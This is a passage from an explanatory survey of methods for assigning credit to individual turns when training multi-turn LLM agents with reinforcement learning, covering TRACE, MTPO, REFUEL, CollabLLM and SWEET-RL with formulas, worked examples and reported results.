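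The judge may also distinguish between replies less finely than the method suggests. In the one dialogue that Zhang and colleagues print, about someone who has learned to park, 11 of the agent's 12 replies got identical marks. The study included no shuffled-credit control to test whether the differences between turn scores mattered.

### TRACE

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests turn-level credit on a different problem, in which an agent searches documents for up to 60 steps before answering a question. Like RREDCoT, TRACE measures progress by how probable the known correct answer has become.

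1. After each tool call, show the search so far to a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Compute the average log-probability it gives to the words of the correct answer. Remove the minus sign and add 0.1 to get the remaining gap, d.
3. Give the tool call the credit log(d_before / d_after).
4. Average this with the credit of the next two calls, giving later ones less weight, so that a search shares in the credit for the page it led to.
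5. Add a fraction of the result to GRPO's ordinary advantage.

If the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and then falls to 1, the three calls get rewards of 0.69, 0 and 0.69 before averaging. The useless second call can't raise the total, which depends only on the first and last gaps. This avoids the problem in the shop, because a lookup gets credit as soon as it makes the answer easier to guess.

The percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed set of documents, was:

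| Model | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Equal credit alone produced four fifths of the total improvement, and TRACE then added about 6 points. TRACE also outperformed GRPO on three other benchmarks that required searching the open web.

The ablations used the smaller model. Sharing credit with later calls worked well over a moderate distance, but the longest distance lowered the score to 28.9, slightly below plain GRPO. Giving the turn rewards too much weight reduced the score to 31.1. Using simple changes in log-probability gave 32.4, compared with 35.5 for the log-ratio. Tao and colleagues caution that these were single training runs. They also compared the settings on BrowseComp-Plus itself, so the gain there may be somewhat overstated. This is less of a concern for the other three benchmarks.

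TRACE and *Coverage, Not Targeting* are compatible, because TRACE keeps equal credit as its base and adds information that the final outcome doesn't contain. That information comes from a short correct answer. Tao and colleagues themselves doubt that the method would carry over to open-ended tasks and underspecified user preferences.

### Learning from preferences between conversations

A developer can also leave the session undivided and ask which of two complete conversations was better. Lang and colleagues call their algorithm for this Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). It values a reply by the probability that the conversation it leads to will be preferred to a new conversation by a comparison agent:

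Q(s_t, a_t) = P(the finished conversation is preferred to one by the comparison agent).

The published definition also subtracts a KL penalty. The comparison conversation starts from the same opening request rather than from turn t, so a reply has to lead to a good conversation overall, not just improve a bad one.

MTPO trains the agent against itself, aiming for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It uses preferences between conversations instead of a score for each one, so it can represent circular preferences, which no set of scores can. For example, raters might prefer a clear teacher to a patient one, the patient one to an amusing one, and the amusing one to the clear one.

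The method still assigns credit, since it estimates the value of each reply, but nobody has to decide what share of the session-level judgment a reply deserves.

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on conversations between a teacher and a student, generated by prompting Google's Gemini. A language model chose the better conversation according to a written definition of effective learning. Training on whole conversations clearly beat single-turn training, and using the preferences directly beat fitting a reward to them first. In a second test, a simulated car dealer tried to get a high price. MTPO did about as well as an algorithm that saw the actual prices, although MTPO was told only which of two sales was better.

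To use MTPO with people, a developer would need pairs of conversations with the same opening and someone to compare them. A user who has had only one conversation can't compare two, and separate ratings from two users would mix the agents' quality with the users' habits.

### Restarting a conversation

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make the comparison more precise with REFUEL, a method that compares two conversations with the same beginning.

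1. Let the current agent talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. Generate two replies, a and b, and continue the conversation to the end after each.
3. Score both complete conversations with an existing reward model.
4. Adjust the policy so that its relative preference for a over b reflects the difference between the scores.
5. Repeat with the updated agent.

If π is the new policy and π_old the current one, the fourth step minimises the average of

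[(1/η) · (log(π(a|s)/π_old(a|s)) − log(π(b|s)/π_old(b|s))) − (R_a − R_b)]²,

where η determines how strongly the policy responds. The formula comes from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(ηQ) and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1. That constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both replies and cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. The unknown difference in Q is then replaced by R_a − R_b, which equals it on average.

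Suppose the agent exchanging the boots is equally likely to ask about their width or to order them at once. The conversation in which it asks gets a score of 4, and the one in which it orders at once gets a 2. With η = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, so the odds of asking rise from 1 to e, or about 2.7. If these were the only possible replies, the agent would now ask 73% of the time. A single pair may mislead because the user's later messages also affect the scores, but events before the split don't contribute to the difference between them.

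REFUEL also addresses a second weakness of single-turn training. The agent learns from conversations that an older policy began, but once deployed it has to continue conversations it began itself, with its own habits and mistakes. Gao and colleagues therefore use the updated agent to generate new beginnings after each update.

In the REFUEL experiments, Llama-3-8B was trained with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's. REFUEL outperformed single-turn methods, especially at later turns, and the trained model beat Llama-3.1-70B on long dialogues. Because the user was simulated and the judge was an LLM, these results don't establish that people would prefer the trained agent.

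In his survey, Zhang explains that such comparisons show what a reply caused only if the two branches start from the same state and continue under the same rules. Replaying the transcript to a language model comes close to this, but a real user can't return to the same state.

He also shows that if a hidden factor influenced the choice of action, recorded text and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or harmed. This is a particular concern for recordings of people, such as the CANDOR calls, where a speaker may have changed the subject because of a frown that the transcript omits. An agent that reads only the transcript can't see the frown, so its random choices between replies are closer to a fair experiment.

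### CollabLLM and SWEET-RL

*CollabLLM* (2025) also rewards a reply according to what follows it. For each candidate reply, a simulated user and the agent play out several short continuations. The method scores these continuations on task success, brevity and how well the agent engages the user, and uses the average as the reply's reward. Even single-turn optimisation can therefore teach the agent to ask a question first.

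The developer needs a convincing simulated user and a way to score the outcome, but no human session ratings. On tasks such as writing documents, *CollabLLM* reports 18.5% better task performance than its baselines on average. In its study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time users spent fell by 10.4%. Training with simulated users thus benefited real users too, although the study did not test how to divide a session rating among turns.

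*SWEET-RL* (2025) does divide an outcome, but it starts from ranked pairs of sessions on the same task. A second model, the critic, gives every turn an advantage, and training fits these advantages so that

P(session 1 is better) = σ(sum of advantages in session 1 − sum in session 2).

This is additive decomposition with rankings instead of ratings. During training, the critic can also receive information hidden from the agent, such as the reference solution to a programming task. It scores several possible replies in each context, and the agent learns to prefer the high-scoring ones.

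In tests on programming and web design, with language models playing the human collaborators, *SWEET-RL* reports success and win rates 6 percentage points higher than those of other multi-turn methods. Part of the gain may come from giving the critic the reference solution, which makes useful questions much easier to recognise. A critic trained only on users' session ratings would not have that solution.
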